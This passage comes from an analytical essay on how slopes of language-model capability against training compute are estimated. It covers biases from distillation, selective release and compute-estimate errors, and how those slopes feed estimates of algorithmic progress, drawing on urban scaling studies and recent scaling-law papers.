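The adjustments remove almost nine-tenths of the apparent extra gain from size between the unadjusted estimate and the last row. The number of workers rose steadily in every labour market, so the unadjusted fit mixed the effect of city size with the effect of time. Even after the adjustments, the slope is steeper within labour markets than across them, the reverse of Kirkley's result for the United States. Keuschnigg's controls may not catch every common trend, so part of the remaining gap could be due to time. But there is no general rule that a snapshot overstates the effect of growth, so a forecaster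 can't correct one by subtracting a standard amount.

Evidence from Brazil seems more favourable to cross-sectional estimates. In *On the relation between Transversal and Longitudinal Scaling in Cities*, Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues (2019) examined GDP in 5,507 municipalities between 1998 and 2014. The cross-sectional exponent stayed close to 1.04, while the slopes within individual municipalities over time were steeper. When the researchers subtracted the rise in the cross-sectional line's intercept from each municipality's growth, the adjusted slopes clustered around the cross-sectional one. They took this as support for the idea that each city's path is a small version of the pattern across the whole system.

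Part of this agreement comes from the method. A least-squares line passes through the average of the points each year. If its slope stays constant, the average city's growth in GDP must equal the rise in the line's intercept plus the slope times the city's growth in population. For a city that grows at the average rate, subtracting the rise in the intercept from GDP growth and dividing by population growth therefore gives the cross-sectional slope, whatever effect population has on GDP. (Ribeiro and colleagues fitted their lines by maximum likelihood, which gives the same line if the scatter is normally distributed on logarithmic axes.) Year effects avoid this problem by comparing fast-growing cities with slow-growing ones.

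The method worked less well for the length of water networks, where the unadjusted slopes were closer to the cross-sectional slope. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest this is because the slope across municipalities was falling during those years.

Estimating the effect of population on wages requires removing the trend, but a forecast of a city's wages in ten years must add it back, preferably as a separate assumption about how fast wages will rise at a given population.

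### Three invented laboratories

Nobody seems to have applied these decompositions to AI laboratories, so using them here is an inference. The numbers in this example are invented. Three laboratories, A, B and C, train their best models with 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP respectively. At each laboratory, ten times the compute would raise the model's score by 15 points if nothing else changed. But with the same compute, B would score 3 points more than A, and C 3 points more than B, perhaps because richer laboratories attract better researchers or can afford better data.

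Every laboratory then increases its training compute fivefold over a year. Algorithmic efficiency triples everywhere, so each operation achieves as much as three did before. Together, these changes have the same effect as multiplying compute by fifteen, which adds 15 × log₁₀(15), or 17.6 points.

| Laboratory | Compute now | Score now | Compute in a year | Score in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁴ | 100 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 117.6 |
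| B | 10²⁵ | 118 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 135.6 |
| C | 10²⁶ | 136 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 153.6 |

The compute slope across the laboratories is 18 points in both years. It consists of the 15 points that compute really adds and the 3 points by which richer laboratories start ahead, as Kirkley's formula predicts. Along each laboratory's own history, the score rises 17.6 points while compute rises by 0.70 factors of ten, which gives a slope of about 25. That slope includes the effect of better algorithms. (The first section's rough estimates for Meta's models show a similar pattern, with about 9 points over time against 5 between model sizes.)

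A forecaster who uses the slope of 18 and knows that compute will grow fivefold predicts a gain of 12.6 points, which is 5 points too low. The slope of 25 gives the right answer for that year, but only because compute and efficiency keep growing in the same proportion. If compute growth slows to twofold while efficiency still triples, each laboratory gains 11.7 points, but the forecaster who uses 25 predicts only 7.6. The slope along each laboratory's history over that year would be 39 points per tenfold increase in compute. It is steeper even though progress is slower, because a similar gain from algorithms accompanies much less growth in compute.

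To forecast correctly in both cases, we would need to know the 15 points per tenfold increase in compute separately from the growth in efficiency. Year effects can separate them only if the laboratories' compute grows at different rates. Suppose C raises its compute tenfold while A and B raise theirs fivefold. C then gains 22.2 points, 4.5 more than each of the others, from an extra 0.30 factors of ten in compute. Dividing 4.5 by 0.30 gives 15, the true effect of compute.

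This works only if algorithms improve equally fast at every laboratory. If efficiency at C rises fourfold instead of threefold, the same calculation gives 21 points. This is a realistic worry because a laboratory whose compute grows faster can probably also run more experiments to improve its algorithms.

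## What a slope fitted across language models measures

The three invented laboratories differed only in their compute and a small head start. Published language models also differ in release date, training data and post-training. Analysts can adjust for some of these differences when they fit a slope. The best argument for pooling many models comes from a method that gives each model family its own line.

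### A separate line for each family

Ruan and colleagues wanted to predict how well large models would do on difficult tasks without training any models. Some model families use compute far more efficiently than others, so plotting all public models' scores against compute wouldn't have helped much. They assumed instead that all families share a few underlying capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities.

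They started with the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. These included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and HumanEval, a programming test. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages of the benchmarks that preserve as much of the variation between models as possible. One weighted average captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three captured about 97%. These three numbers, written S, represent a model's capabilities. Within a family f, they rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

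S = θ_f · log C + ν_f.

Each family has its own slopes θ_f and intercepts ν_f. To predict scores on a new task, Ruan and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve,

expected score = σ(β·S + α),

where σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The constants β and α are the same for every family, so all the models help to estimate them, even though a single family has too few sizes to do so. The curve doesn't use compute, so it can also include models such as GPT-4, whose training compute is secret. When Ruan and colleagues want to express a capability in FLOP, they calculate how much compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it.

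"Observational Scaling Laws" tested its method by fitting it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicting the scores of the other 30. On some of the tasks, such as unscrambling words, other researchers had reported that ability appears suddenly at a certain scale. The predictions followed smooth curves and were much closer to the actual scores than predictions based on training compute. The method also accurately predicted, from weaker models, how GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do on AgentBench, which tests models on tasks with many steps. The formulas were published in May 2024 and checked four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They again predicted scores better than compute did, although some predictions for mathematical word problems were noticeably off.

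These results are impressive, but the predictions used the larger models' own scores on the eight benchmarks, which someone forecasting the models of 2026 in 2024 did not have. (Lafond and colleagues' tests of Wright's law had a similar advantage.) To predict S from a compute budget, the forecaster would need the slopes and intercepts of a family that did not exist yet. The method therefore supports claims like "a model this good at standard benchmarks will be about that good at agent tasks", but it does not provide a general figure for how much ten times the compute will improve performance.

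### The best scores at a given level of compute

Someone planning a training run may care more about what is achievable with a given budget than about the average. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* for models that have been through post-training, which covers everything developers do after the initial training run, such as teaching a model to follow instructions. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve that should lie above 98% of the scores at each level of compute. They do this by penalising a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it.

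Zhang and colleagues chose the 98th percentile over the maximum because the maximum depends on how many people tried. The maximum is also sensitive to outliers. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B got 48% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, while the next-best model with the same base got 8%. The researchers did not investigate the cause, but note that such spikes can come from test questions leaking into the training data.

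Most of the data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which publicly ranked models with downloadable weights until it closed in March 2025. For models with 10²⁴ FLOP of initial training, the curves give attainable scores of 83% on IFEval (which tests instruction following), 54% on MATH Level 5 and 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether these curves hold over time. They divided the leaderboard's models into four periods by date, fitted the curves to one period and checked them against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, more new models than expected scored above the curve, especially in the earliest comparison. They also evaluated about 2,400 models that were not on the leaderboard, some released as late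 as March 2026. The old curves still worked as upper limits except in mathematics, where the best high-compute models scored above them.

This is useful evidence of stability, but the test is easier than it sounds. An error of two percentage points means that up to 4% of new models may beat a curve that only 2% should beat. A flat line that ignored compute missed the 98% target by an average of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. Each period after the first lasted only three months. Zhang and colleagues also compared periods only at levels of compute that both covered, so they did not test whether the curves extend to larger models.

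The limits moved a lot over longer intervals. In a separate analysis by model size, between the earliest and latest dates, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro and from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5. Some of this rise could come from training on more data, which increases compute even if the parameter count stays the same. Among frontier models, scores clearly increased with compute on GPQA Diamond but showed no such pattern on MATH Level 5.

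### One slope for 809 models

Forecasters who want a single figure for the effect of compute have to average over families. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They excluded reasoning models, which do much of their work when answering a question, because the data did not include the compute used at that stage. Their equation is

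ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀ C + δ_t + ν_j + ε.

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, and the left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. C is again training compute. The period effect δ_t captures improvements that all developers share, the developer effect ν_j captures a lasting advantage of one developer, and ε is whatever remains. The period and developer effects play the same role as the constants for years and cities in Kirkley's analysis.

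Across all the models, β is 0.789, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.789, or about 2.2. That would take a model from 50% to 69%. Models vary widely around this average. After allowing for developer and period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

Mertens and colleagues convert the period effects into compute. Suppose that a model from the last period has log-odds higher by δ than a model with the same compute from the first period. We want the factor M by which the earlier model's compute would have to grow to close the gap:

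β·log₁₀(M·C) = β·log₁₀ C + δ.

Since log₁₀(M·C) = log₁₀ M + log₁₀ C, the compute terms cancel and leave β·log₁₀ M = δ. Therefore

M = 10^(δ/β).

For the full sample, δ is 0.692, which gives M = 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. Matching a model from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) would have taken about 7.5 times as much compute in the first period (October 2022 to September 2023).

They also ran the regression on models from ten major developers alone, and then separately on the lower-compute and higher-compute halves of those models. They report M = 7.5 for the full sample. The other three values of M below are calculated from their coefficients, and standard errors are in brackets.

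| Sample | Models | Slope β | Last-period effect δ | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.789 (0.192) | 0.692 (0.128) | 7.5 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 (0.142) | 0.307 (0.230) | 2.2 |
| Their smaller models | 61 | 1.096 (0.240) | 0.257 (0.468) | 1.7 |
| Their larger models | 61 | 0.467 (0.116) | 0.799 (0.271) | 51 |

The same equation gives an efficiency improvement of between 1.7-fold and 51-fold, depending on which models are included. The slope strongly affects M because it is in the denominator of an exponent. The larger models have a period effect close to the full sample's, and if they also had the full sample's slope of 0.789, their M would be about 10.

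These factors are all imprecise. If we treat the errors in β and δ as independent, one standard error either way gives a range of roughly 4 to 14 for the full sample, 1.2 to 4 for the major developers, 0.6 to 5 for their smaller models and 10 to 270 for their larger ones. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the standard errors are clustered by developer, and clustered standard errors tend to be too small with only ten clusters.

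The two halves probably have different slopes, as the gap between 1.096 and 0.467 is about 2.4 times its standard error. The log-odds scale may account for some of this gap. Once scores are adjusted for guessing, a rise from 1% to 3% adds 1.1 to the log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 52% adds 0.08. Small score differences between weak models can therefore produce a steep slope.

The conversion to M also requires the slope to stay constant over time. Mertens and colleagues tested this and found no statistically significant change. But their estimate of the change between the first and last periods is 0.160 with a standard error of 0.193, which is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.5. The shared improvement was also uneven. In the full sample, the period effect had reached 0.702 by the middle period, and the estimates show no further improvement after that.

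The choice of slope also affects their best-known conclusion, that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. To explain the progress from Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, to GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%, they multiply the increase in compute, 3.7 factors of ten, by 0.789. This gives 2.9, more than the observed rise of 2.5 in log-odds. But the 0.789 slope comes from 809 models, most of them much smaller than GPT-4.5. With the larger models' slope of 0.467, the same increase in compute gives 1.7, or about two-thirds of the rise, which still makes compute the largest contributor.

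### Influences other than compute

Distillation is one reason a fitted slope can be misleading. A developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, or trains it on text the larger one wrote. The small model's recorded compute leaves out the compute used for the larger one, so the small model appears very efficient. In Ruan and colleagues' data, Microsoft's Phi-1.5 got 43.9% on MMLU with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and Llama 2 7B got 43.8% with 72 times as much. A line through these two points is almost flat. Ruan and colleagues think Phi stands out because its training data came partly from other models.

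Mertens and colleagues count teacher models as part of a developer's efficiency. They estimate that Microsoft uses compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and some of that advantage probably comes from compute that the data leave out. A developer effect removes this distortion from the slope only if all the developer's models benefit equally. If a developer distils its small models from its largest one, only the small ones benefit, which makes the slope too flat.

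Extra training data can push the slope in the opposite direction. Small models are cheap to run, so developers often train them on far more text than would give the best score for the compute. Meta trained both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. That is 1,875 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and 214 for the larger one. A common formula for a language model's prediction error is

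a/N^p + b/D^q + e,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens and the other letters are constants. More data reduces only the second term, so a small model trained on an enormous amount of text soon gains little from additional tokens. It ends up with a lower score than a larger model trained on less text with the same total compute. Larger models are usually closer to the best balance, so a line through both kinds is steeper than the line a developer could achieve by always balancing parameters and data.

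Post-training can also change scores a great deal without changing the recorded compute, which usually covers only the initial training. When Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the gains were largest on IFEval and MATH Level 5 and much smaller on MMLU-Pro. A slope fitted to mathematics scores therefore depends more on which models received the best post-training than one fitted to MMLU-Pro scores. If developers put most of that work into their largest models, the slope will be too steep. The smaller effect of post-training on MMLU-Pro is a good reason to use that benchmark, as Mertens and colleagues did.

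Even with identical training methods, selective release can flatten a slope, because developers seldom publish disappointing models. Suppose models trained with 10²³ FLOP score 40 on average, models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP score 55, and scores at each level are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The true slope is 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. If developers publish only models that score at least 40, half of the smaller models go unpublished and the average of the rest is 48. Few of the larger models go unpublished, so their average rises only to 56.4. The slope across published models is therefore 8.4 points.

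Leaderboards also contain many versions of the same model. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the 770 leaderboard entries come from only 211 base models. The remaining differences between entries come from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually with little compute. The compute calculation uses the base model's training data for every fine-tuned version, so a hundred versions of one model provide a hundred scores at practically one point on the compute axis. If versions of the same base model shared half of the variation that the regression leaves unexplained, and every base model had the same number of versions, the 770 entries would give about as precise an estimate of the slope as 330 unrelated models.

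Some base models have far more leaderboard entries than others. Zhang and colleagues list 633 entries built on Llama 3 8B alone. A regression that counts every entry equally therefore gives far more weight to the base models that hobbyists and companies like to fine-tune. That might suit a description of the leaderboard, but it makes little sense for forecasting the next frontier model.

### Errors in the compute figures

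Compute estimates for secretive developers can be badly wrong, and such errors flatten the fitted line even if they are right on average. Some models appear too far to the right on the plot and others too far to the left, while their scores stay the same. The cloud of points becomes wider but no taller. If the errors are unrelated to the true compute and to the scores, then

estimated slope = true slope × Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(error)),

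where x is the logarithm of true compute. What matters is the size of the errors compared with the real differences between models.

Suppose the errors in the compute estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, so that a typical estimate is off by a factor of about three. If true compute has a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, the estimated slope is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80% of the true slope. If true compute has a standard deviation of only 0.3 orders of magnitude, as it may among frontier models at one date, the estimated slope is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.25) ≈ 26% of the true slope.

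Epoch AI's confidence labels from the first section suggest how large realistic errors are. The standard deviations in the table are calculated from the labels' 90% intervals, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Label of the estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Share of slope left, compute spread of 1 | Share left, spread of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.29 | 92% | 52% |
| Likely | 0.61 | 73% | 20% |
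| Speculative | 0.91 | 55% | 10% |

In Mertens and colleagues' full sample, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as models at the 5th. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.95 in log10 compute, so errors in compute should distort a simple fit across all 809 models only moderately. But the regression includes developer and period effects, so it compares models from the same developer and period, which differ less in compute. These effects remove some distortions, but they also remove real differences in compute and leave the errors in place.

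Compute estimates are least reliable for the major developers' larger models. Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 models, mostly large proprietary ones, from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and acknowledge that these are very uncertain. All the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which publish little about their training runs, are in the larger half. Bad compute estimates may therefore partly explain why that half has a slope of only 0.467. Mertens and colleagues repeated their main analysis without the 16 models and still found that compute was the main source of progress at the frontier. This supports their general conclusion but does not determine the slope among the largest models.

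Errors in compute distort the factor M even more than they distort the slope. They make the slope too small, and the estimated period effect then includes some of the gains that came from compute. In a hypothetical case, the true slope is 1 and the true period effect is 0.5, so M is 3.2. Average compute is half an order of magnitude higher in the later period. If errors reduce the slope to 80% of its true value, the estimated period effect rises to 0.6 and M to 5.6. If they reduce it to 26%, M rises to about 1,900, and an analyst could report a huge improvement in algorithms that came mostly from errors in the compute data.

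Not every error in the compute estimates shrinks the slope. If someone assigns each undisclosed model the average compute of similar models, the true values scatter around the estimates and the slope need not shrink. If someone infers compute from benchmark scores, the slope may become too steep. The formula therefore indicates how large the problem could be, but dividing every published slope by 0.8 would not fix it.

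### What a single family can show

Comparing models within one family avoids many of these difficulties, because the developer, date and recipe barely change. If the developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens, compute estimates are also fairly accurate. The resulting slope is usually the best estimate from public data of what happens when a developer increases compute and keeps the rest of the recipe fixed.

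Even so, models of different sizes in a family may not share exactly the same recipe. The developer may have distilled the smaller ones from the largest or given them different post-training. Ruan and colleagues note that their assumptions ignore such differences within families. Also, when a developer trains every size on the same number of tokens, as Meta did with Llama 2 and Llama 3, compute increases only with parameter count. The slope then measures the gain from adding parameters alone, which can differ from the gain from adding both parameters and data.

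A family also comes from one moment in the development of training methods. Ruan and colleagues' data on two generations of Llama show how much can change by the next one. On the log-odds scale, without adjusting for guessing, the slopes between the smallest and largest models listed for each generation are:

| Benchmark | Llama 2, 7B to 70B | Llama 3, 8B to 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.09 | 0.69 |
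| HumanEval | 1.07 | 0.61 |

Each slope comes from only two models, so the exact values don't mean much. But they can show how well a forecaster with only Llama 2 results would have predicted Llama 3's scores. Llama 3 70B used 7.5 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Extending the Llama 2 line that far predicts 86% on MMLU, but the actual score was 79%. On HumanEval, the predicted and actual scores are both 52%. That agreement is partly luck. Llama 3 8B scored ten points above the Llama 2 line for its compute, but Llama 3 gained less from additional size than Llama 2 did, and the two differences cancelled out.

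## From a compute slope to a rate of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is hard to observe directly because developers rarely retrain last year's methods at this year's scale. Researchers usually infer it by measuring how much capability rose, subtracting the part that extra training compute should explain, and crediting the remainder to better algorithms and data. The compute slope determines how much they subtract, so any uncertainty in the slope carries over to the estimated rate of progress.

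### The accounting

The method assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score as much as doubling its training compute. Researchers call the product of the two effective compute. If A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and k is the compute slope, then

score = k·log₁₀(A·C) + constant.

Splitting the logarithm gives, for one year,

gain in score = k × (growth of C + growth of A),

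with both growth rates in factors of ten. Rearranging gives the rate of algorithmic progress:

growth of A = (gain in score)/k − growth of C.

As an illustration, suppose the frontier rises by 15 ECI points a year while training compute grows fivefold, or by 0.70 factors of ten. With a slope of 15, a gain of 15 points requires ten times the effective compute. Training compute supplies a factor of five, so algorithmic efficiency must have doubled. Other slopes give very different answers:

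| Assumed compute slope | Growth of efficiency per year | Points a year from compute | Points a year from efficiency | Total gain if compute only doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3× | 7.0 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| 15 | 2.0× | 10.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 1.1× | 14.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

Every row fits the same history, but the choice of slope still affects forecasts. If compute growth slowed to twofold a year and efficiency kept growing at its old rate, the predicted gain would be between 7 and 11 points, depending on which of the three slopes is used (last column).

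An error in compute growth affects the estimate less than an error in the slope does, as was also true of Mertens and colleagues' efficiency factors. If compute had grown fourfold instead of fivefold, a slope of 15 would imply that efficiency grew 2.5-fold instead of twofold. Using the slope of about 5 between the two largest Llama 3.1 models would imply that efficiency grows 200-fold a year, which is hard to believe.

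The slope has to come from models that share the same algorithms. A slope taken from the frontier's own history already includes the effect of better algorithms, as with the invented laboratories. Here that slope would be 15/0.70, or 21.5, and the formula would give zero algorithmic progress, however much there actually was.

Cunningham and colleagues use a value close to the middle row. They define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI and put its elasticity with respect to training compute at about 6.5, which is 6.5 × 2.303, or about 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. They then assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same elasticity, but warn that this assumption fails if algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones.

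### Estimating the slope and the time trend together

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, produced the estimate that many later forecasts relied on. They collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They started from the previous section's formula for the prediction error of a model with N parameters and D training tokens, and added a time trend to each term:

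error = e + a·exp(−ut)/N^p + b·exp(−vt)/D^q.

Here t is the release date in years, and u and v measure how fast each term shrinks when N and D are fixed. Releasing a model a year later has the same effect as multiplying its parameters by exp(u/p) and its data by exp(v/q). Since compute is proportional to N × D, better algorithms alone increase effective compute at a rate of u/p + v/q per year. The scaling exponents p and q are in the denominators, as k is in the accounting above.

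They compared around 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit, and generally dropped the constant e because they could not estimate it well from their data. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), an efficiency gain of nearly threefold a year. This estimate covers only the initial training run, not later improvements such as fine-tuning.

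The formula also gives every model released on the same date the same algorithmic quality, although some laboratories have better methods than others. Parker Whitfill raised this objection, and Epoch AI calls it potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in an informal review of the published estimates, because correcting for it might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. The reviewer also worked on the estimate discussed here. Kirkley described a similar problem for cities; here, the fixed advantage is better methods. The review also gives a wider interval for the estimate, 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, calculated with updated data.

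### Holding the slope fixed

In their 2025 paper on stitching benchmarks together, Ho and colleagues instead first estimated the slope within three model families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, each trained with a single recipe. The average slope was 0.168 units on their scale for every 2.7-fold increase in compute. Judging by the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, one of their units equals about 24 ECI points, so the slope is roughly 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute.

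They then held that slope fixed for all models and let the height of the line vary. For each model, they subtracted the slope times the logarithm of its compute from its capability score. What remained was an offset, a measure of how good the model was for its compute. Among models that set capability records, the offset rose by 0.297 units a year, or about 7 ECI points. Dividing by the slope gives

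exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9,

so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

These estimates can be roughly checked against compute growth. Ho and colleagues found that overall frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. If algorithms supplied 0.297 of that, compute supplied the other 0.253, which at their slope requires compute to grow 4.5-fold a year. Epoch AI separately estimates four- to fivefold growth. The estimates are therefore consistent, but the check doesn't confirm the slope very precisely, because a slope of 0.15 would require 5.4-fold growth and a slope of 0.20 would require 3.5-fold.

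The paper's appendix repeats the estimate with other slopes. The table converts the slopes to approximate ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. The slope in the last row is calculated from the published time trend and efficiency gain.

| Where the slope comes from | Approximate slope | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 10 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 11 | 4× | 1–10× |
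| Llama 3.1 | 7 | 20× | 7–50× |
| All models with compute estimates | 12 | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Regression on compute and release date | 7 | 20× | 7–40× |

The single line through all the models is too steep because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. Its slope includes some of the gains from better algorithms, so the resulting estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. Using more models narrows the interval but doesn't remove this bias. When the regression also includes release date, the slope drops by almost half and the estimated rate of progress rises from 2.7-fold to 20-fold. Ho and colleagues caution that this regression can't reliably separate the two effects, since compute and algorithms improved together.

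The family-based estimate deals with that bias, but it uses only three families with four models each, all from Meta. Llama 3.1 has a much lower slope than the other two, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. They found no evidence that Meta had distilled the smaller models, so they kept the family in the average. Adding Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, along with other models that may have been distilled, lowered the central estimate only from sixfold to fivefold.

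### Frontier progress and the cost of catching up

"Algorithmic progress" covers two rates that forecasters need to keep apart. The frontier rate is how quickly the most capable models would improve if developers improved their methods but kept the same compute. The catch-up rate is how quickly the compute needed to match a given score falls once a model has reached it. Catch-up determines how soon smaller developers can build equally capable models, but the accounting at the start of this section requires the frontier rate.

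Catch-up is easier to measure because it involves no counterfactual. An analyst chooses a score, finds the first model to reach it, and then tracks the later models that reach it with less compute than any before them. A line fitted through those points gives the rate at which the required compute falls. Epoch AI's review lists an estimate of this kind by Scher (2025), with a median fall of 16-fold a year across score levels, although the line for one level implied about 30,000-fold a year. Scher's overall judgement was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

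Numbers that large usually come from comparing a few unusual models. In an example from Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that difference over twelve months implies a 5¹²-fold gain in efficiency, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. But algorithms did not become five times as efficient in a month, and xAI, which built Grok 4, had probably used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI could have at the time. When Ho and colleagues used this method on ten overlapping ranges of capability, the results ran from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

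Catch-up estimates are likely to come out high for other reasons too. The method selects whichever model has the lowest recorded compute, so an underestimate of one model's compute can set the trend. Newer models may also have been trained with the benchmark in mind, and reasoning models use a lot of computation after training that the compute figure leaves out. Taking the median across many score levels limits the influence of outliers but does not correct a bias that affects every level.

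Distillation makes the two rates differ even when the measurements are perfect. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the original training compute. A developer can therefore match an existing model with a small fraction of its training compute. But distillation requires a teacher model, so it helps much less in building a model more capable than any existing one.

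If efficiency at the frontier grew at the catch-up rate of 16-fold a year while compute grew fivefold, effective compute would grow 80-fold, or by 1.9 factors of ten. With a slope of 15, the frontier would gain 28.5 ECI points a year, nearly twice the 15 points in the example. A gain of 15 points would require a slope of about 8. That is within the range of the Llama families, so the catch-up rate could hold at the frontier, but only with a slope near the bottom of the estimates.

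Some catch-up figures are much lower. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Prediction error doesn't reflect improvements in post-training, and GPT-2 was a small model by today's standards. Epoch AI's review also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model with about the same training compute. The later model's much higher MMLU score suggests that efficiency grew 2- to 5-fold a year.

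The review's best guess is 10-fold a year for all stages of training combined, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, though its author says the guess might change from day to day. The interval covers almost every estimate in this section and seems a fair reflection of the evidence. But its two ends imply very different slopes. If ECI rises 15 points a year and compute grows fivefold, 2-fold progress needs a slope of 15 and 50-fold progress needs one of about 6.

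### When an improvement is worth more at larger scale

All these estimates treat an algorithmic improvement as a fixed multiple of compute. If a new method halves the compute needed for a small training run, it should also halve the compute needed for a large one. On a plot of capability against the logarithm of compute, the line moves left but keeps its slope.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that some of the most important improvements made the line steeper. If so, the value of those improvements depends on how much compute a developer has, which can mislead an analyst. In an invented example, an old recipe gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a new one gains 15, and the two perform equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP.

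| Training compute | Points gained by the new recipe since 10²⁰ | Compute the old recipe would need | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 30 | 10²³ | 10× |
| 10²³ | 45 | 10²⁴·⁵ | 32× |
| 10²⁴ | 60 | 10²⁶ | 100× |

Suppose developers use the new recipe throughout and raise their compute tenfold in a year, from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP. An analyst who uses the old recipe as the baseline will correctly calculate that algorithmic efficiency rose from 32-fold to 100-fold, a 3.2-fold gain, even though nobody developed a new algorithm that year. With the new recipe as the baseline, the analyst will find no algorithmic progress, which is also correct.

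Their forecasts differ if compute stops growing. The first analyst, using the old recipe's slope of 10, attributes 10 of the year's 15 points to compute and 5 to algorithms, and expects algorithms to keep adding 5 points a year. The second expects no gain. In the example the second analyst is right, because the extra 5 points came from using more compute with a recipe whose score rises faster with compute.

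Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect in their reconstruction of real progress. They assume that developers train mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network processes each token, with steadily increasing compute. Algorithmic efficiency then appears to grow by about 63% a year when the baseline is the LSTM, which many language models used before the transformer. The growth rate is zero when the baseline is an ordinary transformer, because the mixture-of-experts design has a constant twofold advantage over it.

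### Why frontier data can't settle the question

At the frontier, compute and release date have risen almost in lockstep. Suppose an analyst fits

score = k·log₁₀ C + m·t,

where t is time in years and m is the yearly gain from better algorithms. If compute grows by 0.70 factors of ten every year, then log₁₀ C is 0.70·t plus a constant, and the formula becomes

score = (0.70·k + m)·t + constant.

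The record of frontier scores determines only the sum in brackets. If that sum is 15 points a year, a slope of 10 with 8 points a year from algorithms fits the record as well as a slope of 20 with 1 point a year from algorithms (both are rows in the first table). Nagy and colleagues had the same problem with technology costs when they put time and cumulative production into one formula.

Real models don't lie exactly on the compute trend, so a regression can produce an estimate, but an imprecise one. When two explanatory variables have a correlation of ρ, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. For an assumed correlation of 0.95, that factor is about 10, so the standard errors are about three times as large. An analyst would need roughly ten times as many models to recover the lost precision.

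Developers distil small, recent models more often than others, which makes release date look more important than it was. This can limit how much these models help separate the effects of date and compute, even though they combine a late date with little compute. Large models from less efficient developers also distort the estimate, by making compute look less useful.

Allowing the slope to change adds another unknown. Ho and colleagues tried this in their 2024 paper, with three versions of their formula that gave models different scaling exponents, including exponents that changed over time. Their preferred version, with fixed exponents, explained about 91% of the variation in models left out of the fit, while the alternatives typically explained between 88% and 91%. The fixed version's advantage is too small to rule out the possibility that some innovations made the line steeper. Ho and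 colleagues also assumed a constant slope in their 2025 paper, because they didn't have enough frontier models at widely different levels of compute to test the assumption.

### Experiments at several scales

An experimenter can avoid the problem by training an old recipe and a new one today, on the same data and at several sizes, so that compute varies independently of date. If the new recipe saves the same multiple of compute at each size, the improvement is independent of scale, but if the multiple grows with size, the improvement depends on scale.

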